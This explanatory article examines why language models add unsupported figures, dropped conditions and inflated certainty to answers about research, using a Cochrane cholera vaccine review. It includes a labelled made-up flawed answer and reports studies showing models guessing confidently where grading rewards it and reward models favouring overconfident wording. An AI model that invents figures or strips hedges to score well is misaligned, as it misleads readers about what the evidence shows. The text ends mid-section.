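# Unsupported detail in language-model answers about uncertain scientific evidence

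## What an unsupported detail is and how it differs from a factual error

An unsupported detail is a specific statement that the available evidence does not back, whether or not it is true. Any writer can produce one, but the problem has become pressing because people now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, what research has found. Researchers usually qualify their findings by giving a range for a number, naming the group they studied, writing "may" where they cannot write "does", and saying what has not been studied. A model may leave out these limits, or fill a gap with a figure, a mechanism or a degree of certainty that no study supplies, and readers cannot tell from the wording alone that the detail was invented.

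### How researchers mark uncertainty

A hedge is a word or phrase that marks a claim as tentative, such as "may" or "suggests". A condition is a limit on where a finding holds, such as the population, dose, comparison or length of follow-up. If a drug lowered blood pressure in men over 60 during a 12-week trial, a reader who drops the age, sex and duration is left with the broader claim that the drug lowers blood pressure in anyone, for any length of time.

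A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty in an estimate as a range of values that fit the data, by convention at the 95% level. A wide interval means that the data fit many possible answers. Even a narrow interval leaves out some sources of uncertainty. Santesso, Glenton and colleagues (2019) point out in *GRADE guidelines 26* that the calculation uses factors such as sample size and the variation within and between studies, but doesn't account for flaws in how the studies were conducted, differences between the participants and the people in question, or unpublished results.

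In a systematic review, reviewers search for all the research that meets criteria fixed in advance, assess its quality and, where they can, pool the results. In medicine, many reviewers then judge the certainty of the evidence for each result using GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), rating it high, moderate, low or very low. *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) lists five things that determine the rating: risk of bias in the studies, inconsistency between their results, indirectness (the studies asked a somewhat different question), imprecision, and publication bias. A high rating means the reviewers are very confident that the truth lies near the estimate. A moderate rating means they think it probably does but could be substantially different. A very low rating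 means they expect it to be substantially different.

Santesso and colleagues assign set wording to each level of certainty. They chose the wording after workshops and a survey of 110 people, most of them specialists in review or guideline methods. A treatment with high-certainty evidence "reduces" an outcome. With moderate certainty it "probably" or "likely" reduces it, with low certainty it "may" reduce it, and with very low certainty the writer should state that the evidence is very uncertain. Deleting "probably" therefore raises the stated certainty from moderate to high. In the paper's example, a review of waiving fees for cataract surgery found that uptake nearly doubled (a ratio of 1.94, with an interval from 1.14 to 3.31), but the certainty was low. An author who reports the increase without the rating presents as fact an effect the reviewers considered only possible.

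The right hedge for a claim often depends on its conditions. In a sample table from Schünemann and colleagues, probiotics at a given dose "probably" decrease diarrhea in children under five who take antibiotics, based on moderate-certainty evidence from 1,474 children. In children over five, they "may" do so, based on low-certainty evidence from 624 children, with an interval that includes a small increase in diarrhea. "Probiotics prevent diarrhea in children" is easier to read but omits the hedges and the age groups.

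### How a language model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, given the question and the text so far, and picks one. The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, and further training shapes the replies to suit users. Many current systems also perform retrieval, which means finding documents and giving them to the model before it answers. Even with retrieval, the basic step doesn't distinguish a percentage that a trial produced from one that merely fits the sentence.

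People call a language model's wrong output hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) broadly defines it as "plausible yet nonfactual content", often with no sign that the model made it up. Applying that definition requires knowing the facts. When the evidence is too uncertain for anyone to know them, "unsupported detail" is the more useful term, because a checker can look for what supports a statement without first finding out whether it is true.

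### The cholera vaccine review

A review of cholera vaccines from Cochrane, a non-profit organization that synthesizes evidence on health care, will serve as an example throughout. *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera* (Saif-Ur-Rahman, Mamun and colleagues, 2024) covers five randomized trials with 462,754 participants in Peru, India and Bangladesh, found in a search up to February 7, 2023. Its main results also appear in the appendix to *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the MedEvidence benchmark. The review is a good test case because the question "how well do these vaccines work?" has no single answer.

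The trials measured a risk ratio (RR), the risk of cholera among vaccinated people divided by the risk among people who received a placebo. The reviewers converted it to vaccine effectiveness (VE):

VE = (1 − RR) × 100%

For Dukoral, one of the vaccines, the risk ratio was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.65. Subtracting each figure from 1 gives an effectiveness of 76%, with an interval from 35% to 92%. The data therefore fit a vaccine that prevents about a third of cases and also one that prevents nine in ten. The reviewers rated this result as high certainty, so a reader who sees only the rating would not guess how wide the range is.

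The table gives all the review's estimates for cholera cases. The intervals for effectiveness come from the same formula.

| Vaccine and doses | Outcome | Follow-up | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Effectiveness (interval) | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dukoral, two doses, with or without a booster | Cholera | 2 years in one trial, 5 months in the other | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.65) | 76% (35% to 92%) | High |
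| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera | 1 year | 0.63 (0.47 to 0.85) | 37% (15% to 53%) | High |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera | 2 years | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81) | 64% (19% to 84%) | Moderate |
| Shanchol, two doses | Cholera | 5 years | 0.20 (0.15 to 0.26) | 80% (74% to 85%) | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Cholera | 6 months | 0.60 (0.47 to 0.77) | 40% (23% to 53%) | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Cholera | 2 years | 0.61 (0.53 to 0.70) | 39% (30% to 47%) | High |
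| Shanchol, one dose | Severe dehydrating cholera | 6 months | 0.37 (0.28 to 0.50) | 63% (50% to 72%) | High |
| Shanchol, one dose | Severe dehydrating cholera | 2 years | 0.50 (0.42 to 0.60) | 50% (40% to 58%) | High |
| Euvichol and Euvichol-Plus | No trials found | | | | |

The review contains eight estimates, from 37% to 80%, each correct for its own row. They are relative figures, so the number of cases a vaccine prevents also depends on how common cholera is. A vaccine with a risk ratio of 0.24 prevents between seven and eight cases per 1,000 people if 10 of them would catch cholera unvaccinated, but less than one if only 1 would. Santesso and colleagues warn that relative effects are often misleading for this reason.

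Some of the rows need careful reading. The Dukoral estimate pools a trial that followed children and adults for two years with one that followed adult men for five months. The two-dose Shanchol figures rise from 37% to 80% as follow-up lengthens, although one would expect a vaccine's protection to fade. In an earlier Cochrane review, protection from older killed vaccines was 54% after seven months and 46% after a year. The one-year Shanchol estimate pools two trials with 241,631 participants, while the five-year estimate comes from one trial with 54,519, so the rise does not necessarily mean that protection increased.

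The two-year Shanchol result is the only one rated as moderate certainty. The reviewers lowered its rating because the two trials found effects of different sizes and nobody could explain the difference. They are therefore unsure how large the benefit is but have little doubt that it exists. They still use the verb "reduces" for this result, as they do for the high-certainty results, so only the rating beside the number shows the lower certainty. A summarizer who copies the sentence but leaves out the rating overstates the certainty.

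Many readers will care most about the empty row at the bottom. The reviewers note that Shanchol's manufacturer had decided to end production by the close of 2023. That leaves Euvichol-Plus, which has the same formula, as the main vaccine for mass campaigns, though no randomized trial had measured how well it works. Saif-Ur-Rahman and colleagues consider it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to Euvichol because the two vaccines produce comparable vibriocidal responses, meaning antibodies that kill the cholera bacterium. The plain-language summary on the web page for the review, Cochrane's *Oral killed cholera vaccines for preventing cholera*, makes a stronger claim, that all vaccines of this type are "equal in their ability to kill cholera bacteria". Human writers changed "comparable" to "equal" and described a response in vaccinated people as a property of the vaccine, even though the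 original wording was a page away in the same document.

### A constructed answer and its errors

Suppose somebody asks what the Cochrane review found about the effectiveness of oral cholera vaccines. The answer below was made up to show typical faults and did not come from a model.

> Constructed example: Oral cholera vaccines work well. Dukoral is 76% effective. Trials have firmly established that two doses of Shanchol prevent 64% of cases over two years. Shanchol's effectiveness falls from 80% at one year to 37% at five years. Euvichol is 69% effective after two doses.

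Every number except the last appears in the review, and the tone is that of a competent summary.

The 69% figure for Euvichol is the plainest kind of unsupported detail, because the reviewers found no trials of Euvichol and gave no estimate for it. A writer could still have offered a figure honestly, for instance "Shanchol prevented an estimated 64% of cases over two years, and the reviewers think it reasonable to expect something similar from Euvichol". That sentence shows the inference and its starting point, while the constructed answer leaves out both and presents 69% as a measurement.

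"Dukoral is 76% effective" gives a real figure but omits the conditions that apply to it. The estimate is for two doses, taken as planned, in trials in Peru in the early 1990s with at most two years of follow-up. Without those conditions, a reader may apply the figure to a single dose or to the tenth year after vaccination, or conclude that Dukoral works better than Shanchol, which no trial in the review tested. This is overgeneralization, which means restating a finding more broadly than its source does, usually by dropping a condition.

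The sentence on two doses of Shanchol gives the correct number, doses and follow-up, but "firmly established" overstates the certainty of the result. The reviewers gave this result a moderate rating and said the true effect could be substantially different. Certainty inflation means restating a claim more confidently than its source does.

The sentence about Shanchol's fading protection is an ordinary factual error. The answer swaps two percentages from the review, which gives 37% at one year and 80% at five. Anyone with the table can check this in seconds. But the error is more believable than the correct figures because it fits what people expect of vaccines, so a reader without the table has little reason to check.

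### Truth and support are separate questions

The swapped percentages and the Euvichol figure differ in how a checker could detect them. A factual error, like the swapped percentages, contradicts a known answer, but an unsupported detail often can't be checked this way because the study that would supply the answer doesn't exist. A statement can be true or false whether or not the evidence supports it.

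| | The review supports it | The review does not support it |
|---|---|---|
| True | "In pooled trials, two doses of Shanchol reduced cholera cases by an estimated 37% at one year." | A made-up figure for Euvichol that later research happens to confirm. |
| False | "Two doses of Shanchol probably prevent about 64% of cases over two years", if better trials one day put the effect far lower. | "Shanchol's effectiveness falls from 80% at one year to 37% at five." |

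The lower left cell holds supported statements that later turn out to be false. A moderate rating explicitly allows for this possibility, and the writer of such a statement has done nothing wrong. The upper right cell holds unsupported statements that are true by luck. The Euvichol figure in the constructed answer belongs in the right-hand column because it is unsupported, but nobody yet knows whether it is true.

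An unsupported figure can easily match a published one by luck, as the 69% in the example does. *Effectiveness of the Euvichol® oral cholera vaccine at 2 years* (Matias, Guillaume and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 people with cholera in Haiti with 60 people from the same neighborhoods, and estimated that two doses were 69% effective. A checker who searched for the figure would find this paper and might accept the claim. But the interval runs from −71% to 94%. A negative effectiveness means more cholera among the vaccinated, so these data fit a raised risk as well as almost complete protection. The estimate also depends on the analysis, rising to 77% without the adjustment for schooling and to 84% if only the eight patients with a positive stool culture count as cases.

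A later, larger study by Khanam, Islam and colleagues (2025), *Evaluation of oral cholera vaccine (Euvichol-Plus) effectiveness against Vibrio cholerae in Bangladesh*, compared 226 patients with watery diarrhea in Dhaka who tested positive for cholera with 552 who tested negative. Two doses were 66% effective over a year. Effectiveness was 79% among people aged five and over, but 12% among children aged one to four (interval −95% to 60%), so the study gives no clear sign that the vaccine protected the younger group. An answer that gave only the 66% figure would mislead parents of toddlers the most.

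The published figures for two doses include 62%, 66%, 69%, 77%, 79%, 81% and 84%, counting the 81% estimate from Zambia that Matias and colleagues cite and the 62% that Khanam and colleagues found for their first six months. Any guess between 60% and 85% is within four points of one of these figures, so a match between an answer and some paper is weak evidence that the answer came from research.

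Whether a detail is supported also depends on which body of evidence it is checked against. These studies are observational, and the Cochrane review included only randomized trials, so the Euvichol figure has no support in an answer about what the review found. In an answer about how well Euvichol works, the figure does have a source, but the estimate is so imprecise that giving it without its interval still claims more than the evidence supports. A checker has to decide which body of evidence counts before judging any sentence.

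Unsupported details are also hard to catch because they appear alongside accurate ones. A reader who spot-checks the constructed answer might find both 76% and 64% in the review, conclude that the writer had it open, and trust the invented detail too. Checkers can avoid this by breaking an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that they can check alone, and looking for support for each. Even then, "Dukoral is 76% effective" will pass if the checker compares only the number and not the rest of the claim.

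### Uncertain evidence and an uncertain model

A model should sometimes answer "I don't know" instead of adding unsupported detail, but that answer is ambiguous. It can mean that the research has not settled the question (evidential uncertainty) or that the model lacks knowledge of the findings (model uncertainty).

Euvichol is a well-documented case of evidential uncertainty. Cochrane reviewers searched several databases and two trial registers up to February 2023 and found no randomized trials of the vaccine. "I don't know how effective Euvichol is" is therefore the wrong reply from a system that has the review, because it leaves out that finding. A good reply would report the search result and its date, and say that the reviewers thought it reasonable to apply the Shanchol results to Euvichol because the two vaccines produce comparable antibody responses. It could add that observational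 studies have appeared since. Each of these is a definite statement that a reader can check, so the system doesn't need to hedge about its own knowledge.

The one-year result for Shanchol is the opposite case. The evidence is of high certainty, but a model without access to the review may be unable to produce the figure reliably. The model should then abstain, meaning decline to answer or to give a particular detail. Writing that "the evidence on first-year protection remains unclear" would present a gap in the model as a gap in the literature. That statement would itself be an unsupported detail, because a claim that evidence is unclear needs support just as a percentage does.

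An ordinary phrase like "It is unclear how well Euvichol works" could mean that nobody has run a trial, that trials exist and disagree, or that the speaker has not looked. Polzak and colleagues separate some of these meanings in MedEvidence, which has different answers for "insufficient data" and "uncertain effect". A reader needs to know which meaning applies to decide whether to wait for a trial, read the existing ones or ask somebody else.

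### The dispute over what counts as a hallucination

Whether an unsupported detail counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers in language processing first used the word for text that was unfaithful to a given source, such as a summary that added something. With large language models, the meaning spread to false statements about the world, and then to conflicts with instructions or logic. The standard division into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucinations has also shifted. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic one, in the older usage that Kim and colleagues describe, adds something that cannot be verified from the source, while Cossio defines it as inconsistent with the training data or reality. An invented figure that happens to be true is therefore extrinsic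 in the older sense but may not be a hallucination at all under Cossio's definition.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, put the disagreement into formulas. Take a reference text R and split an answer into claims. Write R ⊨ c if the reference gives sufficient evidence for claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c if it contradicts c. The two criteria are then:

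- Reference faithfulness: the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ c fails.
- Factual correctness: the answer is a hallucination if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or which is a specific factual claim (a name, a date, a number) and is untrue.

Reference faithfulness and factual correctness give the same result when an answer contains only the correct response, contradicts the reference, or adds a false detail. They differ when a correct answer adds something true that the reference lacks. If the reference is the single word "Paris", the answer "Paris, which lies on the Seine" is a hallucination under reference faithfulness but not under factual correctness.

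To see how often this happens, the team took 900 answers from three small models to general-knowledge questions. One annotator labeled all of them for factual correctness, and a second, who labeled 300, largely agreed. Seven language models then judged the same answers twice, first for faithfulness to the reference and then for factual correctness. Of the 499 answers that the first annotator had labeled correct, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 under the faithfulness instructions and 76 under the factual ones. Claude Opus 4.7's count fell much less, from 84 to 54, apparently because it applied the faithfulness instructions more leniently. Changing a few lines of the judge's instructions can therefore change the measured hallucination rate severalfold for the same answers.

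Applied to the constructed answer, with the Cochrane review as the reference, the criteria come out as follows.

| Claim in the constructed answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| "Dukoral is 76% effective" | Flagged by a strict judge, because the review backs the figure only under conditions | Likely to pass, because the number is in the review |
| "Firmly established" that Shanchol prevents 64% over two years | Flagged, because the rating is moderate | May pass, because the number is right and the fault lies in the tone |
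| 80% at one year, falling to 37% at five | Flagged | Flagged |
| "Euvichol is 69% effective" | Flagged | Depends on which outside source the judge consults |

Both criteria give one verdict for a whole answer, and the swapped percentages make this one a hallucination under either. If somebody corrects that sentence, the answer is still a hallucination under reference faithfulness but may pass under factual correctness, even though it still has an invented figure, an omitted set of conditions and an inflated rating. A judge who checks the Euvichol claim against the study from Haiti will find a match, but one who uses the study from Dhaka will find 66% and could decide either way.

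Valjakka and colleagues argue that benchmarks of general knowledge should use factual correctness, and they make a good case for such benchmarks. A reference answer of a few words is not meant to list everything true about its subject, so a judge can't infer anything from a detail's absence. They do not extend the argument to summaries or to answers from retrieved documents, where faithfulness to the source may be the right thing to measure. Questions about scientific evidence resemble those tasks. When reviewers search the literature for trials of Euvichol and find none, the absence of a figure is itself a result, and an answer that supplies one misreports the review even if the figure turns out to be correct.

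Kim and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning incorrect answers given without any expression of uncertainty, because these give the reader no cue to check. In an audit of 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors whom the team surveyed, 23 said that the field should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said that their own work had done so. The confusion also affects measurement. When the team re-evaluated 14 published methods, those meant to detect hallucinations flagged expressions of uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors.

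They also classify confident errors by asking the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording produces the correct answer, the error is a "semantic illusion", and changing the prompt may fix it. If none does, it is a "confabulation", and the model probably needs new information. The test works well for the swapped Shanchol percentages. It works for the Euvichol figure only if the examiner first decides that the correct answer is "no trials found", because no wording can produce a correct percentage when nobody has measured one.

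Kim and colleagues' definition excludes unsupported details that are stated with uncertainty. If the constructed answer had read "I am not sure, but Euvichol may be about 69% effective", they would class it as expressed uncertainty, and a benchmark based on their definition would not count it as a hallucination. The warning helps the reader, but the review still does not support the number, and someone could copy it into a slide without the warning. For answers about uncertain evidence, it seems safer to record whether the evidence supports each claim, whether the evidence contradicts it, and how confidently the answer states it. A single hallucination rate combines these three things, and the reader cannot separate them again.

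## Why language models supply details the evidence lacks

Researchers have traced unsupported details to several stages of a language model's development. In initial training, a model learns to predict text, and text about research is full of numbers. Developers then compare models on tests that usually reward guessing more than admitting ignorance. A familiar name can trigger an answer even when the model has little information about it, and a strong association can override information the model does have. Training on people's preferences can also favor confident wording. Most of the experiments used questions about people, places and everyday choices, so applying their results to hedged scientific findings requires justification.

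### Prediction from text

Reports of vaccine trials nearly always give an effectiveness percentage, a number of doses and a length of follow-up. A model trained on such reports learns to include a percentage in a sentence beginning "Two doses of Euvichol were". It can generate that percentage from the pattern of other reports, even though no randomized trial has produced one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that language models would make this kind of error even if every sentence in their training data were true. Their standard example is a birthday. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's date of birth, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in April 2026 as *Evaluating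 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

Language models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout their training data. Birthdays follow no such patterns, so a model can't infer them in the same way. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs if it has enough labeled photographs, but it can't learn to predict a pet's birthday from a photograph, however many it is trained on.

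### The error bound

The proof compares writing a text with a simpler task, judging whether a given text is valid. Let X be a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid texts V and errors E. Let p be the distribution of the training text, which by assumption contains no errors, and let p̂ be the distribution the model has learned. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

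Now suppose an examiner sets a test. Half the items come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The examiner uses the model as a classifier: a text x counts as valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Call the share of wrong labels err_iiv, for "is it valid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

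The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. If T is the set of texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, then δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, where p̂(T) is the probability the model gives to T and p(T) is T's share of the training distribution. Pretraining keeps δ small, because if δ were large, scaling the probabilities of the texts in T up or down would improve the model's predictions.

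The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can go wrong. It can accept an error when the model gives that error a probability above 1/|E|. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. The classifier can also reject a valid text when the model gives that text too little probability. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on its low-probability texts as the training distribution does. Few of those texts are valid, so most of that probability is on errors.

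The bound can be very close to the actual error rate, as the example of a single birthday shows. If the model has no information about the date, it gives each of the 365 days a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. It is correct on the half of the test made up of errors and wrong on the other half, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. A model guessing uniformly errs 364 times in 365, which is also about 99.7%.

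### Facts that appear once

A second theorem covers facts with no pattern behind them and links the error rate to how often the training data repeat them. Take N training examples, each a question followed by either an answer or an abstention. A question is a singleton if the data answer it exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. If the correct answers are random and independent of one another, then with a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

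err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here E_c is the set of wrong answers to question c, and the minimum runs over all questions. For birthdays with 100 million training examples, the second and third terms add up to about 0.02. If 20% of the examples are singletons, a calibrated model errs at least about 18% of the time. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once in a sample to estimate the share not yet seen. Kalai and colleagues also show that some training method comes close to this error rate, so the bound can't be much higher. The bound holds even if the training data contain many examples of "I don't know".

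The theorem suggests that models should do better on a study's main result than on the figures around it. Abstracts, reviews and news stories repeat the main result of a large trial, but the interval for young children in the Dhaka study of Euvichol-Plus may appear in only one paper. This is an inference from the theorem, which nobody in this work tested on trial results.

This inference has two limits. Published works get many mentions, on home pages, in CVs and in other papers, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens instead because neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. Second, unlike birthdays, effect sizes are not evenly spread, so a guess can easily land near a published figure, as the Euvichol estimates showed.

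The theorems also apply only to a model that has had no training beyond pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could avoid hallucinating entirely by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would not be calibrated in the sense of δ. Later training is supposed to move models in that direction, so we need a further explanation of why they still invent details.

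### How grading rewards a guess

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Under this scoring, guessing has a higher average score than abstaining whenever the chance of being correct is above zero.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer, while an abstention still earns 0. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, a slip that the *Nature* version corrects.) The average score for the same guess is then

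0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8

so the model does better to abstain. For any target, the guess pays only if the chance of being right is greater than t.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 3 or 4 points to an answer that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with problems such as hallucinations, so an invented answer may score higher than an honest "I don't know".

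The effect is visible on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The team tested two OpenAI models on it, first with no scoring rule in the question and then with a note that errors carried no penalty and the model should make its best guess.

| Model | Scoring rule in the question | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
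| GPT-5-mini | No penalty for errors | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | No penalty for errors | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without a stated rule, a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. With a 3-point penalty, the same answers would average −0.46 points per question for GPT-5-mini and −2.10 for o4-mini, both lower than the score of a model that never answered. In the lower half of the table, where the question invited a guess, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time, so much of its caution depended on the instructions.

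In a second experiment, in February 2026, the team tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. When the question stated a 1-point penalty, the safeguard raised every model's score. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which means they kept answering when the stated penalty made abstaining the better choice.

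These experiments show which methods and models rank higher on a scoreboard. They do not measure how much of a model's guessing comes from developers choosing data and training methods by such scores, which is harder to establish. OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The argument is about developers' incentives, and a lab that ignored the leaderboards could already train its models to abstain.

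### Familiar names

The theory treats a model as a set of probabilities and does not explain what happens inside it when it answers or declines. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments that examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers identified features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognizable concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

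The researchers found that one group of features, active for any question, made the model reply by default that it had too little information. When the question named somebody well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" feature suppressed this default and the model answered. When the question used an invented name, Michael Batkin, the default was not suppressed and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model consistently replied that he played chess. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the features changed the answer.

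The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. A person's name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even when the model has almost no other information about them, and the model then produces a plausible answer. Questions about research seem prone to this error. A model may recognize common terms such as "Cochrane" and "cholera vaccine" without having an obscure detail such as the effectiveness of two doses at two years. The experiments did not include such questions. They covered short prompts on one model, and Anthropic notes that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation. The HalluHard benchmark, discussed below with retrieval, compares niche items with fabricated ones.

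Besides the familiarity of a question's subject, the kind of detail requested also seems to matter. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four models about 15 relations, such as the constellation of a star or the chief executive of a company. They invented 200 subjects for each relation so that the only right response was to decline. The models were Gemma-7B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, all small by current standards.

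Inside a model, a list of numbers represents each subject and each answer. A relation is linear if one fixed formula gets from the first list to the second for every pair:

ô = W s + b

Here s represents the subject, ô is the predicted representation of the answer, and W and b are fixed for the relation. The team fitted W and b on real examples, such as real stars and their constellations. They measured how much closer in direction ô was to the true answer than s was, using examples not used in the fitting. The improvement was 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

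The more linear the relation, the more often the models invented an answer, with correlations from 0.58 to 0.84 across the four models. This is probably because a general formula can produce a constellation for any star, real or not. No such formula works well for naming a chief executive, which is probably why the models decline more often there. The correlation also held in two larger Mistral models, at 0.90 for the one with 24 billion parameters and 0.58 for the one with 123 billion.

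When the models answered questions about real subjects, they were more often right about the more linear relations, but their errors about those relations were also more often plausible. For example, one model named Nike, a company that does make products, as the developer of the iISO flash shoe, a camera part. For less linear relations, the models more often named people who do not exist.

Lu and colleagues stress that they found a correlation and did not establish the mechanism. Some relations also have few possible answers, such as those whose answer is a country, and this alone could make guessing easy. The team's controls reduce this worry but don't remove it. If the result extends to research, models might invent a vaccine's type or a drug's class more easily than the name of a trial's lead investigator. Effect sizes may behave differently from both, because they are numbers and the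 relations in the team's examples link one named thing to another.

### When a common association wins

A model can also have the relevant facts and still give the wrong answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a test for this from 2,925 pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives two names, a description that fits both people, and a fact that rules out one of them. The team also asked the models, which had no web access, about the deciding facts separately, to tell whether a model lacked a fact or had it but failed to use it.

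Error rates ran from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. GPT-5.2 erred on 10% to 12% of questions, depending on how much reasoning it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred on 24% with little reasoning and 6% with more. Across the models and settings, between 36% and 80% of the errors came on questions where the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and at most 5.5% came on questions where it had answered both incorrectly. Gemini helped write the questions, which may partly explain its low error rate.

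When the team put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst erred on 3.4% of questions. But in a second set of 500 everyday choices, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek, even though the question included the deciding condition. In the team's example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there.

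Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often associations appear in the training data. In their mathematical model, the odds of the wrong answer over the right one grow with the ratio of the two associations' frequencies. This result depends on the assumption that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two answers. But the prompt contains the deciding fact, which should shift that balance, so the assumption takes for granted much of what the theory has to explain. The team also did not measure the frequencies, because they could not see the training data.

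Every model the team tested erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. This rules out the simplest version of the explanation, that models just prefer famous names, because that preference would have led to more errors in these cases. The team concludes that the errors depend on the association between a particular person and a particular award, institution or field.

The swapped Shanchol percentages in the constructed answer illustrate this kind of error, since a model could have both figures and still put them in the order people expect. It is less clear whether the same mechanism makes a model strengthen or weaken a hedge. In one test of hedging, described in the next section, a model's prior belief in a claim did not predict how much it distorted the claim's certainty.

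### Preference training and hedges

After pretraining, developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They have people choose the better of two answers, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those choices, and then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model scores hedged answers too low, this training will remove hedges.

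Early evidence showed that readers respond strongly to how confidently an answer is worded. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer introduced by different phrases. They relied on it 96% of the time after "I am certain it's", 68% after "It is likely it's", and never after "I am not confident, maybe it's". If developers count reliance as success, a system that hedges would therefore score lower. The figures do not show that readers were wrong, since ignoring an answer that comes with a warning can be sensible.

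*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whatever the quality of the answer. Language models trained with these reward models came to express more confidence in their answers than their performance justified. The researchers reduced this mismatch in two ways while keeping performance comparable. One method included confidence scores in the reward model's training, and the other adjusted each reward by comparing it with a running average of past rewards.

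The bias had not gone away by March 2026, when *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested a further set of reward models. Its authors set out the order in which an unbiased reward model should score four kinds of answer. Write r for the score, C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one, and +U for an added expression of uncertainty:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A wrong answer with a warning should score at least as well as the same answer without one, but all the reward models in the study significantly preferred the answer without the warning. When the correct answer expressed uncertainty, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. The study's correction method significantly reduced the bias in every model, which suggests that developers can fix much of it if they look for it.

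Even this ideal ordering fits research evidence poorly, because it treats uncertainty as an addition to an answer that is already correct. When a result has moderate certainty, "probably" is part of the correct answer, and an answer that omits it should score lower.

Sometimes developers penalize hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, reduces the reward when a caption contains too many words such as "possibly", "probably", "seems" and "may":

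R ← R × exp(−0.1 × max(0, n_amb − n_free))

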